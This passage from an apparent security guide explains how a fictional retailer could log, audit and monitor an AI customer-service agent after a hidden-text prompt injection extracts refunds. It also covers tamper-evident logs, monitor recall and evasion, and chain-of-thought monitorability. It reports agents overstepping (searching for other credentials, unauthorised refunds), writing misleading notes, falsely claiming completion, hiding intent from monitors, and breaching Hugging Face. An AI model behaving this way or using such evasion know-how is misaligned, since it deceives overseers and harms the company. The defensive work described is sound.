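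Sampling and hashing reduce the volume further but lose evidence. The table shows the effect of each on the records of the attack in which somebody sends the coffee-machine email from 20 accounts and receives five refunds. The figures are based on an assumed 512 bytes per hash, including metadata such as the time, user and model.

| Method | Volume over 180 days | Evidence of the attack |
|---|---|---|
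| Full capture | 1.8 TB | The text of all 20 sessions |
| Random 10% of sessions | 180 GB | 88% chance of keeping at least one of the 20; 41% chance of keeping at least one that paid out |
| Random 1% of sessions | 18 GB | 18% and 5% |
| Hash and metadata for every call | 46 GB | A record of all 20 sessions, but no text |

Random sampling works for measuring average response times. Investigators need particular sessions, though, and software that decides at the start whether to keep a record cannot predict which ones they will need. To inform this decision, OpenTelemetry asks developers to supply the operation, provider, requested model and server address when a model call begins, but all four would be the same in the attack as in a normal session.

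The Isle of Man centre suggests keeping a hash and metadata when full prompts are too sensitive to store. An investigator can use the hash to check whether an email on the mail server is exactly what the model received, but cannot read the text from it. Nor can the investigator use it to find a reworded version of the attack, since changing one character produces an unrelated hash. Hashing protects long texts better than short ones, because anyone who has the hash can hash every possible six-digit order number and look for a match.

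Pellworth would do better with a mixture. It could keep everything for 30 days, and after that keep metadata for every call but full traces only for sessions that included a refund or triggered an alert. If 5% of sessions qualify, that takes 300 GB for the latest month, 75 GB for older traces and 38 GB for older metadata, or about 413 GB in total. But if nobody notices a data leak for two months, there may be no text left to examine. Legal retention duties may also rule out early deletion.

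### A log that reveals changes

Months after an incident, an auditor may ask whether anyone has edited the traces. A tamper-evident log makes later changes or deletions detectable, usually with a hash chain:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)

Here record_i is the current record, h_(i-1) is the hash of everything up to the previous record, and || means joining the two end to end. H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

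In a toy version of the chain, the records are refunds of $38, $180 and $25, and the starting hash is 0. Each new hash is the remainder when 7 times the previous hash, plus the refund, is divided by 101. The first hash is therefore 38. For the second refund, 38 × 7 + 180 = 446, which leaves a remainder of 42.

| Record | Original hash | Hash after somebody changes $180 to $18 |
|---|---|---|
| $38 | 38 | 38 |
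| $180 | 42 | 82 |
| $25 | 16 | 94 |

If someone changes only the amount, the record no longer matches its stored hash, 42. A more careful intruder also replaces the hashes 42 and 16 with 82 and 94, which makes the log consistent again. An auditor can detect this only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, 16, stored where the intruder could not change it. The same comparison reveals the removal of the last record, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the remaining chain, ending in 42, is still valid.

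Bindschaedler and colleagues tried such changes at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events. A plain chain detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed changes to the final event. With a separate hash added for each batch of 100 events, those were detected too. Only an outside copy exposed a fork, in which somebody keeps two different histories that are each valid.

Engineers call storing the hash elsewhere "anchoring". *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which applies the method to robots, notes that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history could disappear without immediate detection. It suggests anchoring after every privileged action in high-risk systems. Pellworth writes a million trace records a day, so anchoring once a minute would leave about 700 records between anchors. Pellworth could also anchor after every refund.

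Where to keep the anchor depends on who has to trust it. For internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. *aiAuthZ* (2026) likewise suggests storage that prevents changes to saved files, or a public transparency log. Outsiders may want more, because a log under the operator's control still requires them to trust the operator, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. Pellworth and a supplier could agree on an independent timestamping service.

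Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain can be useful when the parties have not agreed on a neutral third party. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-fee network. Pellworth would pay $23 a day, which seems unnecessary for disputes over kettles.

The chain itself needs little processing time or storage. In the same tests, recording each event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes. At a million records a day, that would be 48 seconds of processing and 512 MB of storage. The tests ran a simulated workload on one computer, so real systems may be slower.

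None of this originated with AI. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents. Earlier research also established a limit that Bindschaedler and colleagues accept. Once an attacker fully controls a computer, the chain can protect old records but cannot ensure that new ones are true.

### Events that never reached the log

If the software never writes the $180 refund, the toy chain contains only $38 and $25 and ends in 89. Every hash is correct, and the outside copy is also 89. An auditor would find no problem, because nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it.

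In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool. They then made aider leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence to it in another 14. The chain still verified in all 28 runs. They also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

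Records can also go missing by accident. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the tool rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It discarded replies, for this or one other reason, in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The researchers judged 33 of 365 unaltered records in the study misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and nothing in those 33 distinguished them from the rest.

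The best model reader flagged 49% of altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers got much better results by keeping their own ledger of the traffic between the tool and the model and comparing it with the tool's log in both directions. On runs for which they had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. These were short coding tasks in a controlled environment, so a company should expect more mismatches from crashes and repeated requests.

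A second record is necessary, according to Zhao, because without evidence outside the agent's log, an action the software failed to record can look the same as one that never happened. Signing the log doesn't help, since the signature covers only what was recorded. The second record has to come from a system the agent doesn't control, especially if the agent might interfere with its own monitoring.

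Pellworth already has such a system for refunds. Each night, a program can check that every payment has a matching tool call in the traces and every successful refund call has a matching payment. If it finds 5,000 payments but only 4,998 calls, a crash, a suppressed record or a person using the agent's credential may explain the two extra payments.

Zhao's case has the same ambiguity. A mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, and the agent's log shows three. People also use the account, so an auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth. Pellworth can avoid much of that uncertainty by giving the agent a credential that nobody else uses.

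This comparison would not flag the coffee-machine refund, because the refund appears in both systems. It only checks whether the trace is complete, so somebody still has to read the trace to find the white text.

### Evidence and privacy

Full traces contain what people wrote, which helps investigators but also means that anyone who steals the traces gets all of that text. Pellworth's would include names, addresses, complaints and the occasional card number that a customer pastes into an email. Employees' prompts can be just as sensitive; Uber, for example, found credentials in them.

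Software can redact some sensitive data before storage. Card numbers and many access keys have recognisable patterns, so rules can remove them with little loss of evidence. Names and medical details in ordinary sentences are harder to find, and a filter broad enough to catch them may also remove part of an injected instruction. Pellworth could replace each card number with the same code every time it appears, so that investigators can see that 20 accounts sent refunds to the same card without seeing its number. If a password leaks, somebody has to change it as well as redact it.

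Access limits can protect the data that remains. If content is kept in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends, engineers can study errors and response times without reading customers' emails. Incident responders could open the sessions linked to an alert or complaint, and the system should log who opened which session. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event with its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot derive the others from them. However, anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a subpoena, can open every event in it.

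The design in *aiAuthZ* allows old text to be deleted without breaking the chain, because it chains hashes of the content instead of the content itself. After the retention period, the software erases the encrypted text, keeps the rest of the row and adds a record of the erasure. An auditor can still verify the chain and see that a decision took place. Such erasure may not satisfy European data-protection law. Bindschaedler and colleagues think this depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still be linked to a person, and they do not claim that their own method is sufficient.

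Traces also let the company monitor its employees. A trace that reveals a leaked key may also show how often someone asks for help and what they don't understand, or contain a draft complaint about their manager. The security team needs these records for incidents, but managers might want them for appraisals. The law varies by country, but whatever it permits, Pellworth should tell staff what it records, keep traces out of performance reviews and require a second person's agreement before anyone searches by an employee's name. Staff who expect their manager to read every prompt may switch to unapproved tools, where the company has no traces of their work.

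Some model providers offer zero-retention settings, which delete prompts and answers after each call. This leaves fewer places where customer data can leak, but it also removes an independent copy of the calls. In Dai and colleagues' runs with GPT-5.5, the provider's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' ledger byte for byte, which helped confirm that the ledger was accurate. With zero retention, Pellworth could not make that comparison or recover a prompt that its own software failed to save. The setting is still reasonable if a separate team runs the gateway and keeps its own copy of the calls there, where the application cannot access it.

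## Detecting attacks and unsafe actions in the records

Pellworth's traces contain the white text from the coffee-machine email, but a person can read only about 480 of the day's 100,000 sessions, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. The usual detectors are fixed rules on tool calls, guard classifiers, anomaly detection, decoy credentials and model reviewers. They differ in what they can detect and what they cost, and all of them sometimes flag harmless sessions. Attacks are so rare at Pellworth that false alarms can outnumber real alerts by a hundred to one.

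### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose 10 of a day's 100,000 sessions are attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags nine of the attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless sessions. Its precision, the share of alerts that concern a real attack, is therefore 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

Now suppose a second detector examines only the flagged sessions, and keeps 90% of the true alerts and 2% of the false ones.

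| | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts a day | 9 | 8.1 |
| False alerts a day | about 1,000 | about 20 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 29% |
| Recall | 90% | 81% |
| Staff time, at ten minutes an alert | 168 hours | under 5 hours |

The work in the first column would take 21 people all day, and the work in the second would take one person until mid-afternoon. But with the second, Pellworth misses almost one more attack a day.

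*Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI tools for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), gives a general method for this calculation. A stage's likelihood ratio is its recall divided by its false-positive rate, and the final odds are the starting odds multiplied by every stage's ratio. For Pellworth, the final odds are (10 / 99,990) × 90 × 45, or about 0.41 to 1, which is the same 29% probability.

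This calculation assumes that the stages' errors are independent, so a harmless session that the first stage wrongly flags must be no more likely than any other harmless session to be wrongly flagged by the second. The survey warns that this assumption often fails when both stages use models from the same family, because they tend to make mistakes on the same inputs. If the second stage kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, Pellworth would have 200 false alerts and a precision of about 4%. The survey recommends using a second stage from another provider or one that uses different evidence. Pellworth has different evidence in its order database, which customers can't change by sending an email.

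### Fixed rules on tool calls

A fixed rule compares a tool call with conditions written in advance. Pellworth could flag any refund made more than 30 days after delivery, any second refund on the same order and any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. Compliance staff may add rules based on legal requirements. Ordinary code can check all of these with very little computation, gives the same result every time and can report which condition triggered the flag.

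Rules can be very accurate when the company knows exactly what it has authorised. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a gate that checks whether a browser agent's approval of an access request falls within the user's task. The gate allowed all 73 authorised runs and rejected all five attempts to approve access for the wrong account. However, the researchers gave it a correct statement of the task's limits. In normal use, other software would have to infer those limits from the user's request, and each error would cause a wrong approval or refusal. Pellworth's refund rules avoid this problem because the price, card and delivery date are already in a database.

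Rules find only what somebody thought to look for. The date rule, for example, misses an injection about a recent purchase.

Rules also help decide which actions need a closer look. In *StepShield* (2026), a test of how early monitors intervene when agents misbehave, rules settled 74.2% of steps and passed the rest to a language model at $0.0003 a step. Pellworth's agent makes about 400,000 tool calls a day, so having a model check all of them at that price would cost $120 a day, or $31 if rules settled the same share first. However, any step that the rules settle wrongly never reaches the model.

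### Guard classifiers

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, two widely available guard classifiers, take a policy and a passage of text as input and output "safe" or "unsafe". They need little compute because the models are small and their outputs are very short.

A classifier can flag only content that fits one of its categories. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that the guard models they tested have no category for prompt injection. The coffee-machine email contains nothing violent, hateful or obscene, so such a model would probably not flag it. Pellworth would need a classifier trained on injections.

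Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that scans web pages, files and other tool results before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reads them. When a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the software adds a warning and passes the text on. A false alarm therefore does very little harm, but the defence relies on the agent to heed the warning.

Developers who run their own models can use an activation probe, which takes less computing power and looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes earlier research that put a probe in front of a language-model classifier. The combination achieved most of the classifier's performance and used little more computing power than the probe alone. Pellworth can't use a probe because it rents its model and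 can't see these internal numbers.

Even a good injection classifier would have trouble with some of Pellworth's emails. The white text in them says that the returns team inspected the machine and approved a refund. Honest customers sometimes write the same thing because it is true, so telling the two apart requires checking Pellworth's own records.

### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector builds a baseline of normal activity and flags large departures from it. Suppose Pellworth normally refunds 40 coffee machines a day, with a standard deviation of 6 (a measure of how much the number varies from day to day). A jump to 120 refunds would be 13 standard deviations above normal, and any detector would flag it. Five injected refunds would raise a normal day's total to 45, which is common on ordinary days.

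Counting refunds per card instead would reveal the same attack if all five refunds went to one card and hardly any card normally receives more than one a day. The team has to choose in advance which totals to watch.

Anomaly detection is well suited to catching attacks that consume resources. Dehghantanha lists running up a company's bills as one of attackers' goals, which they can pursue by trapping an agent in a loop, making it produce very long outputs or causing excessive searches. A session at Pellworth normally makes five model calls, so one with 200 stands out.

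The calculations take little computing power, but the team has to keep the baseline up to date. A sale, a faulty batch of kettles or a new model version can change normal behaviour overnight and set off hundreds of false alarms. If the team builds the baseline during an undetected attack, the baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks like a real key or password but gives access to nothing. The security team leaves it where an intruder might search, such as a settings file, and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so false alarms are rare. If one harmless session in a million triggered the alert, Pellworth would get a false alarm about every ten days.

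Decoys can also reveal an agent that oversteps its authority when no attacker is involved. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and, without asking for permission, began searching settings files for other keys. If it had found and tried a decoy key, the security team would have known immediately.

Pellworth's customer-service agent has no access to settings files, but the team could add a few fictitious customers to the order database. A lookup of one would suggest that somebody is using the agent to browse other people's orders. The team would need to keep a private list of the decoys to recognise an alert caused by a routine database check.

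Decoys require almost no resources, but they detect only attacks that touch them. The coffee-machine customer asked about a real order and received a real refund, so no decoy would have helped.

### Model reviewers

A model reviewer is a language model that reads a trace and judges whether the activity was authorised and safe. At Pellworth, it could connect the white text, the delivery date, the 30-day policy, the refund and a reply that doesn't mention the refund. Somebody could write a rule for each fact, but the reviewer can combine them without a prior description of this attack.

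It is also the most expensive detector. If the system prompt appears only once, a Pellworth trace contains about 52 KB of text, or roughly 13,000 tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, reviewing every session would cost $1,300 a day, while reviewing only the 1,009 sessions flagged by a first stage would cost $13.

A cheap detector can find more problems than an expensive one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. When each detector could flag 10% of sessions, a cheap one that looked at the structure of the trace found 72% of the false claims, while the best model reviewer found 13%. Half of the cheap detector's alerts were false, and each method found some cases that the other missed. The false claims weren't attacks, but they resemble the misleading note that Pellworth's agent left on the coffee-machine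 ticket.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A detector can check an action while the software holds the tool call, or it can review the session after it ends. A check before the refund can prevent the loss, but it must finish within seconds and without information about what the agent will do next, and every false alarm delays an honest customer. A later review can use the whole session, including the misleading reply, but by then Pellworth has already paid the refund.

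*ScopeJudge* (2026) tests model reviewers that check the actions of security-testing agents before they run. It treats missed violations and false alarms differently because a missed violation goes ahead and does harm, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a person for approval. Too many false alarms cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

Approval fatigue can be severe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The company's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code,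 so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, Pellworth shouldn't assume that a manager who approves refunds all day will notice an unusual one.

The choice between checking before and after can depend on how easily Pellworth could undo the action:

- **Order lookups and policy searches** change nothing, so the team can review them afterwards. A rule should still stop the agent from opening another customer's order.
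- **Replies** can't be recalled. A quick check for other people's names, addresses and card numbers belongs before sending.
- **Refunds** can wait. If Pellworth holds each one for an hour, a slower reviewer has time to read the whole session before the money leaves.

### Judging one step or the whole trace

Some attacks are visible in a single step, such as a refund to the wrong card, while others become visible only when a reviewer considers several steps together. Pramod and colleagues tested reviewing steps individually and together on about 6,200 synthetic traces. Some traces contained prompt injections, and others contained a harmful task that the user had split into harmless-looking requests. The table gives the recall of three reviewers, all using the same small model, with the false-positive rate held to 10% or less.

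| What the reviewer judged | Divided tasks | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message on its own | 78% | 82% |
| The whole conversation so far, for harmful intent | 96% | No usable setting: at least 63% false positives |
| The agent's latest action, in light of the conversation so far | 94% | 99.7% |

Context helps, but the middle row shows that the question the reviewer is asked also matters. In the injection test, the harmless sessions were those where the agent refused the injected instruction. The attacker's text was still in the trace, so a reviewer that looked for harmful content flagged those sessions too.

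At Pellworth, that would be only partly a mistake, because when somebody sends the coffee-machine email from 20 accounts, the 15 failed attempts are a useful warning. Pellworth could use the question about actions to decide what to block, and collect the failed attempts for an analyst to read later.

Pramod and colleagues also measured timing. They gave credit only if the reviewer's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. The reviewer in the bottom row did this in 95% of injections but only 43% of divided tasks, mostly because it flagged too early. In injections, the median interval between commitment and completion was just two messages, which is a strong reason to check a tool call before it runs.

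These figures somewhat overstate how well the reviewers perform. One language model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results, and the researchers chose the alarm thresholds using the same traces they used to report the results. A false-positive rate of 10% would also give Pellworth about 10,000 false alerts a day.

### A two-stage auditor for agent traces

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, combined rules with a model reviewer. Their system, developed at Purdue University, works as follows:

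1. The agent's software sends each event to a separate log that the agent cannot change.
2. When the agent is about to act, fixed rules examine the pending action and the earlier trace. Some rules look at one event, such as a shell command. Others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the session followed by an outgoing transfer.
3. If a rule matches, a language model reads the task description and the agent's recent records, then labels the pending action benign, suspicious or malicious.
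4. One malicious label or three suspicious ones cause the system to block the action and stop the agent.

The language model that acted as reviewer also helped to write the rules. It started with a single general rule, studied the system's mistakes on practice data and proposed changes. The researchers kept a change only if it raised this score:

recall − false-positive rate − 0.1 × (tokens used / tokens used at the start)

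They then replayed 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. Auditing every action found 66 of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 8 of the 68 safe ones, using an average of 47,800 tokens a run. When the rules ran first, the system found 59 unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones, using an average of 14,600 tokens a run, or 69% fewer.

The full audit found ten unsafe runs that the cheaper version missed. In five of them, the rules never selected the decisive action. In two of those five, this was because the recording identified a button by number and left out its label. In the other five unsafe runs, the reviewer saw the relevant actions but judged them too leniently.

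The result is weaker than it looks. The reviewing model's provider had a safety filter that sometimes refused to process a trace, and the researchers counted every refusal as a detection. Of the 59 detections, 14 depended on a refusal, and without them recall might be as low as 56%. The false-positive rate was also unstable, at 6% in the final test but 24% on an earlier set of 33 safe runs.

The bigger difficulty for Pellworth is the low base rate of attacks. More than half of the test runs were unsafe, so 94% of the alerts were correct. With 10 attacks among 100,000 sessions a day, the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about 7 true alerts and 5,900 false ones, a precision of 0.1%. The scoring formula gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false-positive rate. At Pellworth, an extra point of recall would catch one more attack every ten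 days, while an extra point of false-positive rate would add 1,000 false alerts a day, so the company would need to give false positives far more weight.

The researchers also simulated two attacks on groups of agents. In one, an outsider tried to obtain a secret key, and in the other, a compromised agent tried to have a database destroyed. The system caught all 20 attack runs, raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs and used over 80% fewer tokens than a full audit. But each scenario had only ten harmless runs, and a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of harmless runs would still raise no alarms in ten runs about one time in 18.

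### Two stages in Claude Code

Claude Code, a commercial product from Anthropic, allows some actions under fixed rules, including reading files and editing files inside the user's project. A language model checks the rest in two stages before they run. In the first stage, it gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. If that verdict is to block, the same model considers the action again and reasons step by step.

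Anthropic tested this on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones. As in Pellworth's calculation, adding the second stage greatly reduced false alarms but lowered recall. Both stages are the same model with different instructions, so *Agentic Security* would advise against treating their errors as independent. The 17% is also a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 cases.

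In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It would presumably do worse when consent is less clear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks. Claude Code blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's permission and 22 of the 111 permitted ones. The fixed rules had let some of the missed actions through, but the miss rate was still 70% for the kinds of action that reach the model.

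Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into recordings of coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the check, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is more convincing because part of the test used attacks Anthropic had never seen.

Another commissioned test is less informative about detection. With the check switched on, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But only 0.09% succeeded with the permission checks switched off, so there were almost no successful attacks for the check to catch.

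| Detector | Tested on | Recall | False-positive rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue, every action audited | 149 workplace runs | 81% | 12% of runs | 47,800 tokens a run |
| Purdue, rules first | The same runs | 73%, or as low as 56% without refusals | 6% of runs | 14,600 tokens a run |
| Claude Code, first stage | 52 harmful and 10,000 ordinary actions | 93% | 8.5% of actions | One-word answer per action |
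| Claude Code, both stages | The same actions | 83% | 0.4% of actions | Longer reasoning for flagged actions only |
| Claude Code, outside test | 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 19% | 20% of actions | Not given |

Rates per action and per session are not comparable. If a session contains four actions and each has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, about 1.6% of harmless sessions will have at least one. Pellworth could let read-only lookups through, as Claude Code does, and check only its 100,000 daily replies and 5,000 refunds. It would then wrongly block about 420 actions a day. Of these, 20 would be refunds, which staff could easily handle.

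But Pellworth couldn't copy the design without changes. Claude Code's check reads the user's messages, which it treats as the source of permission, and the agent's tool calls. It leaves out tool results, which may contain injections, and the agent's explanations, which may be persuasive but wrong. At Pellworth, the user is the customer, and the white text is in the customer's own email, so the check would have to take permission from the refund policy and the order record instead.

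### Monitoring agents at OpenAI

OpenAI reviews its employees' coding agent sessions after they end. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026), written with some help from an AI assistant, summarises the company's account from March. A model at its highest reasoning setting reads the complete record of each session, including the chain of thought, and grades any problems within 30 minutes of the session's end. Security staff investigate serious problems.

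In about five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. Around 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of which OpenAI's testers set off deliberately, and none reached the highest level. That is at most one alert for every 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to investigate each one.

The evidence on recall is weaker. The reviewer flagged every case that employees had reported, and found others. But employees report only what they notice, and OpenAI said it could not yet estimate how many problems the system misses in real use. Pellworth would have the same difficulty unless it planted its own test attacks. It would also have to pay for the model, so reviewing everything at the highest setting, as OpenAI does, may be too expensive for a retailer.

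Reviewing an agent's work half an hour after it finishes is of little use when the agent works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such an agent. During limited internal use, it did things that earlier tests had not revealed, and OpenAI suspended access. One lesson was that every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

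OpenAI then added a monitor that reads the trace while the agent works. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. This limits the damage without requiring approval for each action, but the user making the decision may have seen many false alarms.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was low severity. It gives no recall or false-positive rate. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out, so another company might have graded its severity differently.

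By September, OpenAI had extended monitoring to outside customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model says that the monitoring covers all external use of the model that involves tools, at a "significant compute cost".

### Reading the chain of thought

A reviewer can learn why an agent did something from its chain of thought, which is its written reasoning. For example, the coffee-machine trace shows a refund that broke company policy. If the agent wrote in its chain of thought that the returns team had approved the payment and wanted it kept out of the reply, the reviewer would know that the injection had worked. If it wrote that the machine had arrived eight days ago, a misread date would be the more likely cause.

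OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to compare reviewers that could read a model's chain of thought with reviewers that saw only its actions and final answers. Reviewers with access to the reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found no sign that training at its scale at the time was seriously reducing this advantage. In a separate study, OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control what they write in their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk yet.

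Developers have since become less confident. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than the previous model and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to avoid detection in tests, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor, so it may need monitoring less. This is only partly reassuring, because monitors are meant to catch the cases where training has failed.

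Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found similar reports from other developers. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind calls its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remains readable. According to Davies and Bearman, this kind of monitoring works only if five conditions hold:

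- The model writes down its reasoning and needs to do so for complex tasks.
- People can read what it writes.
- The text matches the computation that produced the action.
- The reviewer notices harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
- Reading the text adds something to watching the actions.

Several developments threaten these conditions. Newer models can do more without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is designed so that part of its reasoning never appears in ordinary language. OpenAI researchers said the coverage had caused undue alarm, and Davies and Bearman note that the company has not categorically confirmed the design.

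Training can also change the chain of thought. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out without changing what it does. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes. Developers may accidentally include the chain of thought in the grading, or training aimed at the answer may also affect the reasoning because the same model writes both. The paper adds badly chosen rewards to the list. People outside the companies can't easily tell which cause matters most because, as Davies and Bearman point out, the published results come mainly from private tests.

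The weakening matters outside the laboratories too, because OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face if it had been running. Pellworth's first obstacle, though, is access to the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 some Anthropic models left their reasoning out by default, and OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. A summary may omit details that an investigator needs.

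Pellworth can decide to examine a session based on any reasoning its provider supplies, but it should not close an alert because that reasoning looks innocent. Its own records can show that a payment broke company policy, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

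## From alert to containment

At ten one morning, Pellworth's model reviewer flags a $180 refund for a coffee machine delivered eight months ago. It is one of about 28 alerts that day, about 20 of which will be false. The analyst on duty has to confirm the alert, set its severity, find somebody with the authority to act, save the evidence and contain the attack. Later, somebody has to decide when the agent can return to normal work.

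In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's responders took the same steps under much more pressure. They investigated an alert two weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they let the agents continue.

### Confirming the alert

The analyst first checks the alert against a record that the agent didn't write. The payment system shows that $180 went out at 9:52, so the refund is real. The trace shows white text in the email and a delivery date well outside the 30-day policy, so nobody at Pellworth had authorised the refund. A search for the same text finds 12 sessions that morning, three of which ended in a refund.

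An alert can be accurate even when the activity it flags is harmless. For example, Pellworth's own testers might have sent the email. If so, the analyst should be able to find the test plan, and should look for it, because a plausible explanation of how something happened doesn't establish that anyone allowed it.

An alert can be real even when nobody attacked. An analyst who looked only for an intruder would have closed the gym assistant's case. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports on 169 AI incidents that reached the public media between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's agents, and companies may have kept many attacks quiet, so the share could be different now.

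The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends classifying the incident at this point. It was published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open. The framework sorts incidents into five groups: data, models, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Deployment incidents include prompt injection and unexpected actions by an agent. CoSAI's example of an unexpected action is an assistant that closes a curtain when its user says "thanks". The classification mainly helps the analyst decide whom to call.

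### Setting the severity

Security teams usually rate incidents by the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Microsoft points out that some AI incidents fit none of these, such as a model producing dangerous instructions. If the incident form has no category for them, staff file them under "other" and lose useful information. Severity can also depend on context, since a wrong answer about medicine is worse than one in a quiz. Microsoft concludes that a severity scale can guide judgement but can't replace it.

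CoSAI suggests considering the legal exposure, the effect on customers and the "blast radius", meaning how many systems and people the incident could reach. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), written for security staff who don't know AI well, has a severity matrix, a list of factors to consider before declaring an incident, and a section on the blast radius.

Microsoft's *Incident Response Workflow* has a template with four levels, P0 to P3. Pellworth could define them like this:

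| Level | Example at Pellworth | Response |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | The agent uses a credential that nobody gave it, or switches off its own logging | Stop it at once and wake the incident commander |
| P1 | Injected text produces refunds in several sessions | Contain within 30 minutes |
| P2 | One refund breaks policy, with no sign of others | Investigate the same day |
| P3 | An injection attempt fails | Add it to the weekly review |

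The level should depend on what could happen next as well as on the loss so far. At 10:15 Pellworth has lost only $540, but this is a P1 because an attacker who sends 1,000 of these emails will collect about $45,000 if a quarter of them succeed.

*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, recommends setting such thresholds before an incident. Its list covers unauthorised access, scanning, use of credentials, persistence and attempts to bypass controls, each with an agreed action, so the person on duty doesn't have to argue that a small event is serious.

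### Naming a decision-maker

In CoSAI's sample division of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer carries out the decision. Lawyers advise, and communications staff are told. Larger organisations may involve somebody more senior. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) includes a confirmation procedure for the chief AI officer in its plan for extending existing incident response to AI.

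Each extra person involved in a decision can add delay, so Pellworth should require more senior approval only for more disruptive steps. The analyst could pause sessions or switch off unattended refunds without asking anyone. Only the commander could stop the whole agent, unless the commander didn't answer within ten minutes, in which case the analyst could stop it. The lawyers could approve these standard steps in advance.

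The head of customer service will want the agent back as soon as possible, because staff are answering its emails. The commander should therefore decide when to restart it, after hearing from the engineer who knows what the fix covers.

CoSAI recommends discussing a practice incident every quarter. Pellworth should hold at least one of these exercises at night to check that the deputy's phone number still works.

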